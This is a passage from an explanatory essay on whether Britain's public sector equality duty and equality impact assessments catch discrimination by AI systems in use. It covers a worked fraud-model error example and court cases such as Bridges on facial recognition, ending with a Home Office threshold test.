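# Whether equality duties and impact assessments catch discrimination by AI systems in use

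## What equality duties require and how an AI system can discriminate

An equality duty is a legal obligation on public bodies to think about equality while they plan and do their work, before anyone has complained of discrimination. Great Britain has had a single general duty, the public sector equality duty, since April 2011. It applies when a council closes a library, a police force buys software or a minister reforms a benefit. Public bodies usually record how they met it in an equality impact assessment, which sets out how a policy may affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on.

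Some of those policies now involve AI. Public bodies use it, for example, to estimate the risk that a benefit claimant is committing fraud or to compare faces with a police database. Such a system can make more mistakes about one group than another without anyone intending or noticing it. Whether the public body finds out depends partly on what the law requires it to do and partly on which errors it counts.

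### The three aims and whom the duty binds

Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires a public authority to have due regard, whenever it exercises its functions, to the need to:

- eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and other conduct that the Act prohibits;
- advance equality of opportunity between people who have a protected characteristic and people who do not;
- foster good relations between them.

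A protected characteristic is a trait on which the Act forbids discrimination. All three of the duty's aims cover eight of these characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Only the aim of eliminating discrimination covers marriage and civil partnership. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, the duty replaced separate duties on race, disability and sex, and no earlier duty covered age, religion or sexual orientation.

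Discrimination by an AI system falls most obviously under the first aim, but equality of opportunity is broader. It includes the need to remove or minimise disadvantages connected to a protected characteristic, including lawful ones. The duty would apply to a fraud model that sends many mistaken letters to disabled people, even if a court would have found the model lawful.

Schedule 19 to the Act lists the authorities subject to the duty. According to the government guidance *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), it covers almost 200 authorities and categories of authority, including state schools, police forces and local councils. A private company is also subject to the duty when it exercises a public function, such as receiving someone into a privately run prison, but only for that function. A firm that only sells software to a council would not normally be exercising a public function,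 so the council remains responsible for asking questions about the software.

The ban on discrimination reaches further, to private employers and service providers. A delivery driver, Mr Manjang, claimed that facial recognition at Uber Eats had discriminated against him because of his race. Ali-Adib (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that the case settled with no admission of liability.

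Some public functions are partly exempt from the duty. Immigration officers, for instance, need not consider how to advance equality of opportunity by age, religion, or ethnic or national origin, though they must still consider it by colour. The exemption does not cover the aim of eliminating discrimination. The Conservative MP Joy Morrissey is sponsoring a private member's bill, the *Public Sector Equality Duty (Repeal) Bill* (2026), which would abolish the duty.

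### What due regard means

Due regard means real and informed consideration, in proportion to what is at stake. The decision-maker has to work out how a decision affects the three aims and then decide how much weight to give them. According to the government's guidance, reforming a tax or benefit would probably need an assessment in some depth, while a brief look at the effect on disabled people may be enough when buying office equipment.

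The duty does not require a particular decision. In one example from the guidance, a council wanted to close libraries, and local users objected that it had not appreciated the effect on Asian residents. The council had surveyed the users, found that the proportion who were Asian differed from the proportions across its libraries and in the local population, and decided to go ahead anyway. The court rejected the challenge because the council had considered the effect on Asian residents.

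The duty requires a proper process. The decision-maker must consider equality before and during the decision, and cannot pass the duty to an official or a supplier. A body that lacks evidence must identify the gaps and make a proportionate effort to fill them. The duty also covers routine decisions. The guidance gives the example of a council that failed to ask further questions after a homeless man told it about a mental health condition.

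The duty also continues after a policy starts. *Public Sector Equality Duty* advises bodies to evaluate the policy's outcomes and check whether their original assessment was right. This comes close to monitoring in use, which means repeatedly measuring a system's results by group after deployment. But the guidance is not statutory, and it lets each body decide what to measure and how often.

Enforcement is mostly through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body made its decision lawfully. The court may quash the decision, so that the body has to make it again, or only declare a breach. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found a breach in a police trial of live facial recognition. Section 156 of the *Equality Act 2010* rules out private-law claims, so a person cannot sue for damages merely because a body failed to have due regard. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC),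 Britain's equality regulator, can assess a body's compliance, give it 28 days to correct a failure and then apply for a court order.

### How the ban on discrimination differs

The ban on discrimination concerns how a body treats people, so a body can break it even after careful consideration. A council whose software treats everyone fairly may still have breached the equality duty if nobody looked into whether it could discriminate before the council started using it.

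Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It does not require a hostile motive, and except in the case of age the law offers no general defence of justification. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule or practice that looks neutral. Under section 19 of the Act it has four elements:

- the body applies the practice, or would apply it, to people with and without the characteristic;
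- the practice puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage;
- it puts the individual who complains at that same disadvantage;
- the body cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The leading case on these elements is the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), which did not involve AI but fits it rather well. Home Office staff challenged a test required for promotion to certain grades. Consultants had found that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger candidates. Each gap had a 0.1% likelihood of arising by chance, and nobody knew the cause.

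The court rejected the Home Office's argument that the staff had to prove why the test put them at a disadvantage. Claimants have to show a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, but they need not explain the link, and they can use statistics to establish that the group is disadvantaged. The judges sent the claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the test was justified.

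Someone challenging an opaque model is in a similar position to those civil servants. On the court's reasoning, a claimant would have to show that the model produces a gap between groups, but would not have to explain how. The figures needed to show the gap can be hard to get. Ali-Adib, a solicitor at the EHRC, says that cases about AI are rare in the British courts and that the likely reasons include the lack of transparency and the cost of technical experts.

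### Where the law requires an assessment

In England the law requires public bodies to consider equality, but it does not require an equality impact assessment, which serves as evidence that they did so. The EHRC's *Meeting your public sector equality duties*, a guide to digital healthcare technology, describes an assessment as good practice. The government's guidance sets no format and accepts an existing email or minute as a record if it preserves the same information. Public bodies do not normally have to publish the assessment, but they may have to disclose it in litigation or under freedom of information law. The guidance warns that the prospect of publication could have a "chilling effect" on what decision-makers consider and record.

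Wales and Scotland have added rules known as specific duties. *The Equality Act 2010 (Statutory Duties) (Wales) Regulations 2011* require an authority to make arrangements to assess the likely impact of proposed policies and to monitor the impact of its policies in practice. It must also publish a report where an assessment shows a substantial impact on its ability to comply with the general duty. *The Equality Act 2010 (Specific Duties) (Scotland) Regulations 2012* require an authority to assess new or revised policies "where and to the extent necessary" to fulfil the duty, and deciding whether an assessment is necessary does not count as carrying one out. The authority must take account of the results, and publish them if it adopts the policy.

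Neither set of regulations prescribes a statistical test. The obligation to write assessments has not satisfied campaigners. Engender's *Joint Statement from Equality Stakeholders on the Public Sector Equality Duty* (2026), which Scottish equality organisations issued in November, describes compliance as poor and enforcement as weak after 13 years. It concerns public policy in general and gives no compliance figures, so it is evidence of dissatisfaction more than a measure of compliance.

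Northern Ireland has a separate duty, in section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998, which also covers political opinion and whether a person has dependants. Authorities must set out in an equality scheme how they will assess and consult on the impact of their policies. In the Republic of Ireland, section 42 of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission Act 2014 requires public bodies to have regard to equality and human rights, and to address both in their strategic plans and annual reports.

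A public body that introduces an AI system may have to prepare several assessments with similar names:

- An equality impact assessment records how a policy may affect people with different protected characteristics.
- A data protection impact assessment covers the risks of processing personal data, and data protection law requires it before processing that is likely to carry high risk.
- An algorithmic impact assessment examines an automated system and its likely effects; Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire for this.
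- A fundamental rights impact assessment, under the EU's AI Act, covers the effects of certain high-risk systems on people's rights before first use.

### How a system comes to treat groups differently

The EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) attributes bias to the data, people's choices during development, and changes that build up in use. Much of what can go wrong before launch happens in one of three ways.

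Unrepresentative training data is one cause of discrimination by AI systems. Developers commonly adjust a machine learning system to make as few mistakes as possible across all its examples. Suppose that 9,000 examples come from one group and 1,000 from another. Cutting a group's error rate by one percentage point removes 90 mistakes if it is the larger group but only 10 if it is the smaller, so the adjustment tends to favour the larger group. The smaller group's examples also give the system less variety to learn from. The system may then perform well on average but badly for the smaller group.

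An AI system can also discriminate through proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic because they are correlated with it. Postcode, household size or country of birth may each indicate ethnicity. For example, a rule might flag everyone in a district that is home to 30% of one ethnic group and 10% of another. It would flag the first group at three times the rate of the second without using race as an input. Deleting race from the inputs would therefore not remove the disparity, and if the body also deleted race from its records, it could no longer check for one.

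The type of discrimination depends partly on how closely a criterion matches a protected characteristic. An exact match amounts to direct discrimination, as the UK Supreme Court recalled from an older case against Eastleigh council. The council had given free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the rule in effect treated people differently by sex. Few variables in a predictive model match a characteristic exactly, so most proxies would raise a question of indirect discrimination, which a body can try to justify.

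The last way an AI system can discriminate is by learning from biased past decisions, used as labels (the recorded answers it is trained on). Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 500 people who are committing fraud. Investigators check a random 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and catch every fraud among the people they check. Their files will contain about 100 frauds from the first group and 25 from the second. If developers treat everyone else as honest, the model will learn that the first group is four times as risky, even though the true rates are equal. Testing the model against the same files would appear to confirm this false difference.

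These routes can combine. In a hypothetical example from the EHRC, a police force arrests younger people and Black people more than others and releases most of them without charge. It keeps their facial images and uses them to train a system that informs where officers go. This deployment may then reinforce the pattern of arrests. The force suspends the system while it looks for new data "free from bias". A real force might struggle to find such data because its records come from its own past practice.

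### A worked example

Whether a system is biased depends on which errors one counts. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and later learns the truth about every claimant in two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 500 | 500 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Honest and flagged | 200 | 600 |
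| Detection rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |

The detection rate, the share of fraudulent claimants whom the model flags, is 200 out of 500 in both groups. The false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom it flags, is 200 out of 9,500 in group A and 600 out of 9,500 in group B. An honest person in group B is therefore three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group A. Both groups contain the same amount of fraud, so the difference cannot be due to more fraud in group B.

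Accuracy is the share of all claimants whom the model classifies correctly. The model classifies 9,500 people correctly in group A (200 frauds and 9,300 honest people) and 9,100 in group B, which is 18,600 out of 20,000, or 93%. A model that wrongly flagged 400 honest people in each group would also score 93%, with no gap between the groups. Honest claimants are so numerous that a model that flagged nobody would score 95%, even though it would catch no fraud.

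Breaking accuracy down by group helps a little, but the difference between 95% and 91% still looks small, and a reader can't tell from it that three in four of the honest people under investigation belong to group B.

The measures are tied together. If *p* is the share of claimants who are fraudulent, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of flags that are right, then:

false positive rate = *d* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

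For group B, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25, which is 6.3%. If group B had 1,000 fraudulent claimants instead of 500, and the model matched group A on detection (40%) and on the share of flags that are right (50%), it would flag 400 fraudulent and 400 honest people. The false positive rate would be 400 ÷ 9,000, or 4.4%, still about double group A's. When fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that catches any fraud cannot equalise all three measures, so a body has to decide which matters most and say why.

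A real benefits office would also know less than the one in this example. If it investigated only the people the model flagged, it could learn that half the flags in group A and a quarter of those in group B were right. It would not discover the 300 fraudulent claimants missed in each group unless it also checked some people the model didn't flag.

### Why a gap is not yet unlawful discrimination

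Say that group B is an ethnic minority and that the office investigates everyone the model flags. The practice applies to all claimants, but honest claimants in group B are more likely to be investigated. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. In a pilot one hundredth of the size, the same rates would produce two mistaken flags in one group and six in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

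An individual claimant must also have suffered the disadvantage. An honest person in group B would have a good case if the model had wrongly flagged them, but not otherwise. If the claimant proves facts from which a court could find discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the office.

The office can then try to justify the practice. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the main question would probably be whether the practice is proportionate. That depends on what happens to people after the system flags them, and whether a less harmful method would catch as much fraud. Asking for a payslip is easier to defend than stopping a payment. If the system could still catch 200 frauds in each group without one of its variables, and with far fewer mistaken flags in group B, the office would struggle to explain why it had kept that variable.

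Claimants can lose on justification even when the disadvantage is plain. Alongside the Home Office case, the UK Supreme Court decided a Muslim chaplain's appeal about a prison pay scale that rewarded length of service. Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 a year on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, largely because the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002. The court accepted that the scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage but dismissed the appeal, because the employment tribunal had found the scale justified while the service moved to a shorter one, and a higher court could not overturn that finding of fact.

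The government warns in its guidance that a body which has not complied with the equality duty may find it harder to justify a potentially discriminatory measure. An office that had measured its false positive rates by group and looked for alternatives would at least have evidence to put before the court.

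## What courts have required of public bodies that use algorithms

The leading British judgment on the equality duty and AI concerns live facial recognition, in which software immediately compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over a trial of this technology. He lost in the Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges, in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. A second challenge, against the Metropolitan Police in London, failed in April 2026, but the claimants did not rely on the equality duty.

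### The trial in South Wales

South Wales Police began the trial in May 2017 using NeoFace Watch, a program made by the technology company NEC. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force had used it about 50 times by April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

The program converts each face into a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers for every face on the watchlist, producing a similarity score for each comparison. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer. A low threshold causes more false alerts, while a high one misses more people on the list. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it in most systems. The officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether colleagues nearby should approach the person.

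Bridges complained about two deployments. On 21 December 2017 the police parked a van with cameras in a Cardiff shopping street for eight hours, with 919 people on their watchlists. The system produced ten possible matches, of which two were wrong, and the police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 they pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges was protesting. The only alert that day correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and the police took no further action.

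Two mistaken alerts cannot show whether a system is biased. Bridges could not even prove that the cameras had captured his face, and the force could not check. For practical reasons, the force accepted that they had.

He argued that the force had breached the equality duty by never properly considering whether the software might make more mistakes about women and people from ethnic minorities. His claim did not depend on the software having made a mistake about him.

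### Why the Divisional Court accepted the force's assessment

The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, which Bridges's lawyers quote in their *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (Squires, Wills and Goulding, 2020). One question was whether the system could have a "differential impact" by race or sex. The force answered that it could not, because the system "does not define" a person's race or sex, and decided that it did not need a full assessment.

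That answer deals at most with direct discrimination. A system that never labels anyone by race can still discriminate indirectly by making more false matches for one race than another. Bridges's lawyers argued that the force had confused direct and indirect discrimination and had not considered indirect discrimination. The force wrote no further equality assessment before the appeal.

The Divisional Court found in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) that South Wales Police had shown due regard, and it saw "an air of unreality" in the claim. The judges said that in April 2017 the force had no specific reason to suspect that its facial recognition software was biased, and that there was still no firm evidence that it was. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained how facial recognition systems can become biased, but he had not been able to examine this one.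 The court also gave weight to the fact that an officer checked every match, and to the force's continuing review of its deployments.

In discussing the force's data protection impact assessment, the judges drew on earlier cases about the equality duty. They said a court should decide for itself whether a body has met its obligation, but should not second-guess a conscientious assessment. This gives a lot of latitude to a body that has asked the wrong question in good faith.

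Squires, Wills and Goulding replied on appeal that journalists, campaigners and researchers had been reporting bias in such software since before the trial began. They cited a paper in which the error rate for dark-skinned women was more than 40 times the rate for lighter-skinned men. The figure probably comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Matching faces against a watchlist is a different task, so the figure was a reason to test NeoFace Watch but did not predict how it would perform.

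### What the alert figures could show

The force's main evidence on bias came from one of its own officers, Dominic Edgell. He reviewed the 290 alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018. The Court of Appeal gives his figures by sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct alerts | 64 | 18 |
| False alerts | 124 | 84 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 66% | 82% |

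Edgell also compared ethnicity, classing 98.5% of the people in the false alerts and 98% of those in the correct ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity. He attributed the higher share of false alerts among women largely to two women on the watchlists who were "lambs", the software company's term for people whose features are so generic that they match unusually often.

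If Edgell was right about the two faces, that would explain the false alerts, but the women who happened to resemble those faces had still triggered them.

The bigger problem is that these figures do not give the false positive rate. To calculate it, the force needed to know how many innocent men and women walked past the cameras, but the system immediately deleted the data of everyone it had not matched. Women accounted for 84 of the 208 false alerts, or about 40%, so Edgell's figures are compatible with a higher rate for either sex. If half the people scanned were women, the rate was about one and a half times as high for men. If only a quarter were women, it was about twice as high for women.

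The figures on ethnicity are weaker still, because only about three of the false alerts involved people outside the "white north European" category. A false match occurs only if someone on the watchlist looks similar to the person scanned. People from ethnic minorities may therefore have triggered few false alerts because the watchlists contained few people who resembled them, and the same software might have given a different result with a different list.

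The Court of Appeal accepted that the force could not recover the missing information, since it deleted the data to protect people's privacy. But the judges said somebody still needed to test the software because it might be biased. A laboratory can do this without the police keeping the faces of passers-by, by running the software on photographs of people whose identity and ethnicity it already knows and counting the mistakes for each group. Jain had called for a study of the match scores of men and women in general, including those who did not trigger an alert.

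### The supplier's secret training data

Jain's evidence focused on the training data, the faces the developers had used to build the software, because some groups might be poorly represented in it. South Wales Police did not appear to know what the data contained.

Paul Roberts, a manager at a subsidiary of NEC, gave a statement for the police. He said that the collection held roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different regions of the world. But he would not disclose its exact composition, size or sources, which he described as commercially sensitive. Jain replied that the statement was not enough to rule out bias, but accepted that he could not say whether the system had a discriminatory effect without seeing the data.

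Access to the training data would have helped, but it might not have answered the question. Error rates can differ between men and women even when the data contain equal numbers of each, because the photographs may differ in quality or variety. "A wide range" of ethnicities could mean almost any proportions. Measuring the finished product's errors is more direct and need not reveal the supplier's secrets.

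Squires, Wills and Goulding also pointed out that the force did not appear to have secured a contractual right to see the information, even in confidence. A public body can usually obtain such a right more easily before it signs the contract than after somebody has sued.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling on the equality duty. By the hearing, Bridges's barrister had shifted his focus from the wording of the 2017 assessment to the force's continuing failure to investigate. The judges therefore decided a broader question than whether the assessment was good enough.

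The appeal judges said that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by relying on the lack of evidence that the software was biased. The duty exists so that a public authority does not overlook information it should consider, and in this case nobody had looked for evidence of bias. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

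The judges gave several reasons why the force's other evidence did not help:

- Officers who check matches can make mistakes too, especially when they are trying to recognise a stranger. The check also told the force nothing about whether the software was biased.
- The supplier's wish for confidentiality may have been understandable, but the duty belonged to the force, which could not delegate it.
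- The force had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the court case, when it should have been making enquiries of its own accord.
- The duty applies to a trial as it does to anything else. If anything, it is more important to gather information before or during a trial.

A public body must make reasonable enquiries into what it does not yet know about a system's effects on different groups, and keep doing so while it uses the system. The court added that the duty "does not require the impossible".

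Bridges had not claimed that NeoFace Watch was biased, and the court noted in its *Press Summary* (2020) that there was no clear evidence that it was. The court did not set a testing method, a number of faces to test or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. The judges said they hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias.

Bridges also won on two other points. South Wales Police's policies left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, which breached the right to private life. The force's data protection impact assessment was defective because it assumed there was no such breach. The force did not appeal.

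### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was passing London Bridge station when the Metropolitan Police's system matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Holgate and Farbey (2026) record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

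The case shows how an alert can put pressure on somebody even when officers doubt it, which supports the Court of Appeal's earlier point about human checks. It is much weaker evidence about racial bias in the software, because brothers often look alike and a single mistake cannot establish a difference between groups.

Thompson brought the claim with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where and on whom to use the cameras, and so breached the rights to private life, expression and assembly. The judges disagreed and dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allowed deployments only in defined situations, such as at crime hotspots, and set criteria for the watchlists.

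The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not challenge the policy under the equality duty. They raised a concern that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. The court accepted that a policy authorising discriminatory decisions might be unlawful, but the arguments and evidence before it did not persuade the judges that this concern affected the policy. According to Computer Weekly, the judges said that a properly evidenced discrimination challenge might succeed, but that the claimants' lawyer had only "faintly asserted" the point.

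The argument was about where the police send the cameras, not how accurately the software reads faces. The legal academic William Page, writing on the law blog Inforrm, explains that the police divide London into hexagons and score each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter for their policing area count as hotspots. Any bias in the crime data would carry over into the scores. The policy requires authorising officers to consider whether a deployment is likely to affect protected groups, but Page doubts that this would prevent a racially discriminatory choice of location. He calls the failure to develop the argument a missed opportunity.

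In a commentary on the judgment, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues list equality and discrimination among five issues that the claimants had not properly pleaded. They say substantial evidence shows that live facial recognition performs less well on Black faces. The judges did not rule on that evidence, so the judgment does not establish that the Metropolitan Police has complied with the equality duty or that its software treats racial groups equally.

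Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch supports him. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Court of Appeal had heard the case.

### A visa tool withdrawn before a ruling

Some challenges never reach a judgment, including one to a Home Office visa tool. From 2015 the tool sorted visa applications into green, amber and red by risk, partly based on nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a judicial review with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and created a feedback loop, in which refusals of people from certain countries made later applicants from those countries appear riskier.

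In August 2020, days before the Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, but it did not accept the allegations. The applicants got rid of a system they considered unfair, probably much sooner than they would have through a trial and an appeal.

But no court decided whether the Home Office had complied with the equality duty, so other departments with similar tools gained no ruling to follow. A court would also have had to consider how far the law allows such a tool, because the Equality Act lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration.

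### Who has to do the testing in the Netherlands and Canada

Two foreign courts have also ruled against governments that could not show how well their systems worked, though neither court relied on an equality duty like Britain's.

The Dutch case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from several public bodies and used a risk model to pick out people who might merit investigation for benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society groups and two writers challenged the legislation behind it. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, partly because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

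The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. Authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk that it would reinforce stereotypes about people on low incomes or with a migrant background, and could not check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

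The Supreme Court of Canada examined testing in more detail in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess prisoners, including their risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had established whether the tools also worked for Indigenous prisoners.

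Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is accurate. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held, by seven to two, that he did not need to prove this. The service had breached its duty because it had known about the concern since 2000 and kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it. To comply, it would at least have to study whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners and, depending on the results, might have to change them or stop using them. The court rejected Ewert's separate claim under the constitutional guarantee of equality for insufficient evidence.

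Bridges, the Dutch groups and Ewert all won without proving that a system was biased, but the courts required different things of the public bodies. South Wales Police had to make reasonable enquiries, either itself or through an independent tester. The Canadian prison service had to find out whether specific tools worked for a specific group. The Dutch court required a system that others could check, though it did not order the government to run a bias test. It declared the legislation non-binding because the government had not provided such a system.

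The Canadian ruling is the most precise about what the public body has to find out, but it rested on the strongest facts, because the prison service had known of the problem for many years. The Court of Appeal asked more of the police in one respect, because it expected them to investigate even though nobody had produced evidence against the particular product they had bought.

### What judicial review can and cannot do

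A public body can introduce software faster than a court can review its use. The *Bridges* judgment came 22 months after Edward Bridges filed his claim and more than three years after South Wales Police began trialling facial recognition. The force kept using the system in the meantime, and its total number of uses rose from about 50 by April 2019 to 70 by April 2020, according to Squires, Wills and Goulding.

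A public body can also change a policy while claimants are challenging it in court. Thompson and Carlo filed their claim against a Metropolitan Police policy in May 2024, and the police replaced the policy in September, so they had to amend their claim and commission a second expert report. They also settled the original claim, with a payment to Thompson. Big Brother Watch says the legal challenge led to the change. However, Holgate and Farbey note that the police had decided to review the policy in March, before the claim began, so the litigation was probably not the only cause.

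Claimants usually have only three months to apply for judicial review, and they may not know by then that a system has affected them. Because the equality duty is continuing, they can challenge a body's ongoing failure to meet it. Bridges filed his claim more than six months after the second deployment, but he was also contesting the force's ongoing use of the system.

Cost is another obstacle for claimants. The campaign group Liberty supported Bridges, and the two sides agreed not to seek costs from each other because both wanted the courts to clarify the law. Few claimants can count on such an agreement. In the London case, a judge had to deal with an application for cost capping, which limits what the losing side may have to pay.

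Courts also limit the evidence they will consider. Judges in a judicial review rarely settle disputes between experts, and the Court of Appeal declined to choose between Jain and Roberts. In the London case, the High Court refused to admit reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, on how much of London the policy allowed the police to cover. The judges said the reports did not help them with the legal questions. A court working this way can find that nobody tested a system, but it is not well placed to test the system.

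A successful claim may change little in practice. Bridges obtained a declaration that the force had broken the law, but the parties had agreed that he needed no other remedy, so the Court of Appeal did not order the force to stop using the software or to commission a test.

### Whether the burden of testing has moved to government

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the *Bridges* case as answering whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm for discrimination. There is a good argument that the Court of Appeal gave the job to the government. Megan Goulding, one of Bridges's lawyers, wrote in her slides *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021) that public authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence to meet the equality duty. Before the ruling, a police force could defend itself by saying that nobody had shown its software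 to be biased, but it now has to explain what it did to check for bias.

This is a duty to investigate, though, and the ruling did not change the burden of proof in a discrimination claim. The choice of claim mattered in the London case. Thompson and Carlo did not ask the court to decide whether the police had made proper enquiries under the equality duty, so the weak evidence of discrimination counted against them.

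Critics can also object that the duty is about process, and that a body can fix a faulty process by writing a better document. Suppose a police force commissions a test and finds that the false positive rate is twice as high for Black people as for white people. It records the result, considers it seriously and decides that the benefits of catching offenders justify carrying on. The force may well have complied with the equality duty, because the law leaves the weighing of considerations to the decision-maker.

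The objection is right about the outcome, but South Wales Police had to do more to reach it than the objection implies. The Court of Appeal said that a body must carry out the equality duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", so the force could not have complied just by adding a paragraph on indirect discrimination to its 2017 assessment. It would have needed information about the software's errors. Once a force has that information, other people may be able to obtain it, and a claimant could use it in an indirect discrimination claim.

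The objection is stronger when the new document contains poor evidence. A force might cite a supplier's test of an older version, or a laboratory test on clear, well-lit photographs unlike its own camera images. It could then say it had made enquiries, and a judge who avoids technical disputes might accept this. In Essex, for example, a street test later contradicted the evidence the police had relied on at launch. The Court of Appeal made it hard to defend doing no test, but it gave judges little guidance on whether a test was good enough.

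## What an impact assessment written before launch can and cannot show

Public bodies use different forms for their equality impact assessments but tend to follow the same order. Officials decide whether a policy needs an assessment, describe the policy, gather evidence and go through the protected characteristics. They then plan how to reduce any harm, and a senior official signs the document and sets a review date.

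Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, wrote an impact assessment before its trial of live facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin. It was looking for people returning to the UK in breach of a deportation order. A deputy director signed the *Equality Impact Assessment* on 27 October 2025. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition* (2025) page gives 5 November as the publication date, five days before the trial began. The assessment covers every protected characteristic and cites an independent test, so it is much fuller than the one South Wales Police wrote in 2017.

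### Screening and description

Screening is a short check on whether a policy needs a full assessment. Someone on the project often does it before anyone has tested the system. South Wales Police stopped at this stage because they thought software that does not define a person's race could not affect racial groups differently.

The wording of a form can make this mistake easier. The screening question in British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is whether the author believes there might be an impact, and an author with no data could honestly answer no. Devon and Cornwall Police decided to do a full assessment partly because facial recognition was already known to raise concerns about unequal outcomes. Another option is a fixed list, as in the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, a proposal for legislators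 with one annex of systems that always need an assessment and another of systems that do not.

The project team then describes the system, often with the supplier's help. The EHRC warns that staff buying AI may not understand how it works. Immigration Enforcement at least named the product, a version of the NEC software that South Wales Police had used, and gave the threshold as 0.64. It took this setting from Greater Manchester Police, whose equipment it was borrowing.

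Even a good description goes out of date when a system's use changes. In February 2026 Immigration Enforcement's updated *Equality Impact Assessment* added people wanted for immigration-related crimes to the watchlist, but its analysis still concerned ferry passengers, most of them British or Irish. In early November IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering using facial recognition at transport hubs and public events. Later that month, Immigration Enforcement and Greater Manchester Police used it in Piccadilly Gardens, in busy central Manchester. Campaigners who watched the operation describe it in Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026). By early December no newer equality assessment was publicly known, though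 the Home Office may have written one.

Officials also have to decide how much one assessment should cover. In March 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman said, in answer to a parliamentary question about AI in the courts, that her department considers equality separately for each use (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). This is sensible when the tools do different jobs, but it could miss the combined effect of several tools on the same person.

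### Evidence

South Wales Police had relied on a statement from their supplier's side. Immigration Enforcement had better evidence from a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. According to Immigration Enforcement, the test found more false matches for Black people than for white or Asian people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58. At 0.60 and 0.62 the differences were not statistically significant, and at 0.64 there were no false matches. Immigration Enforcement concluded that a threshold of 0.64 would not put any race at a particular disadvantage.

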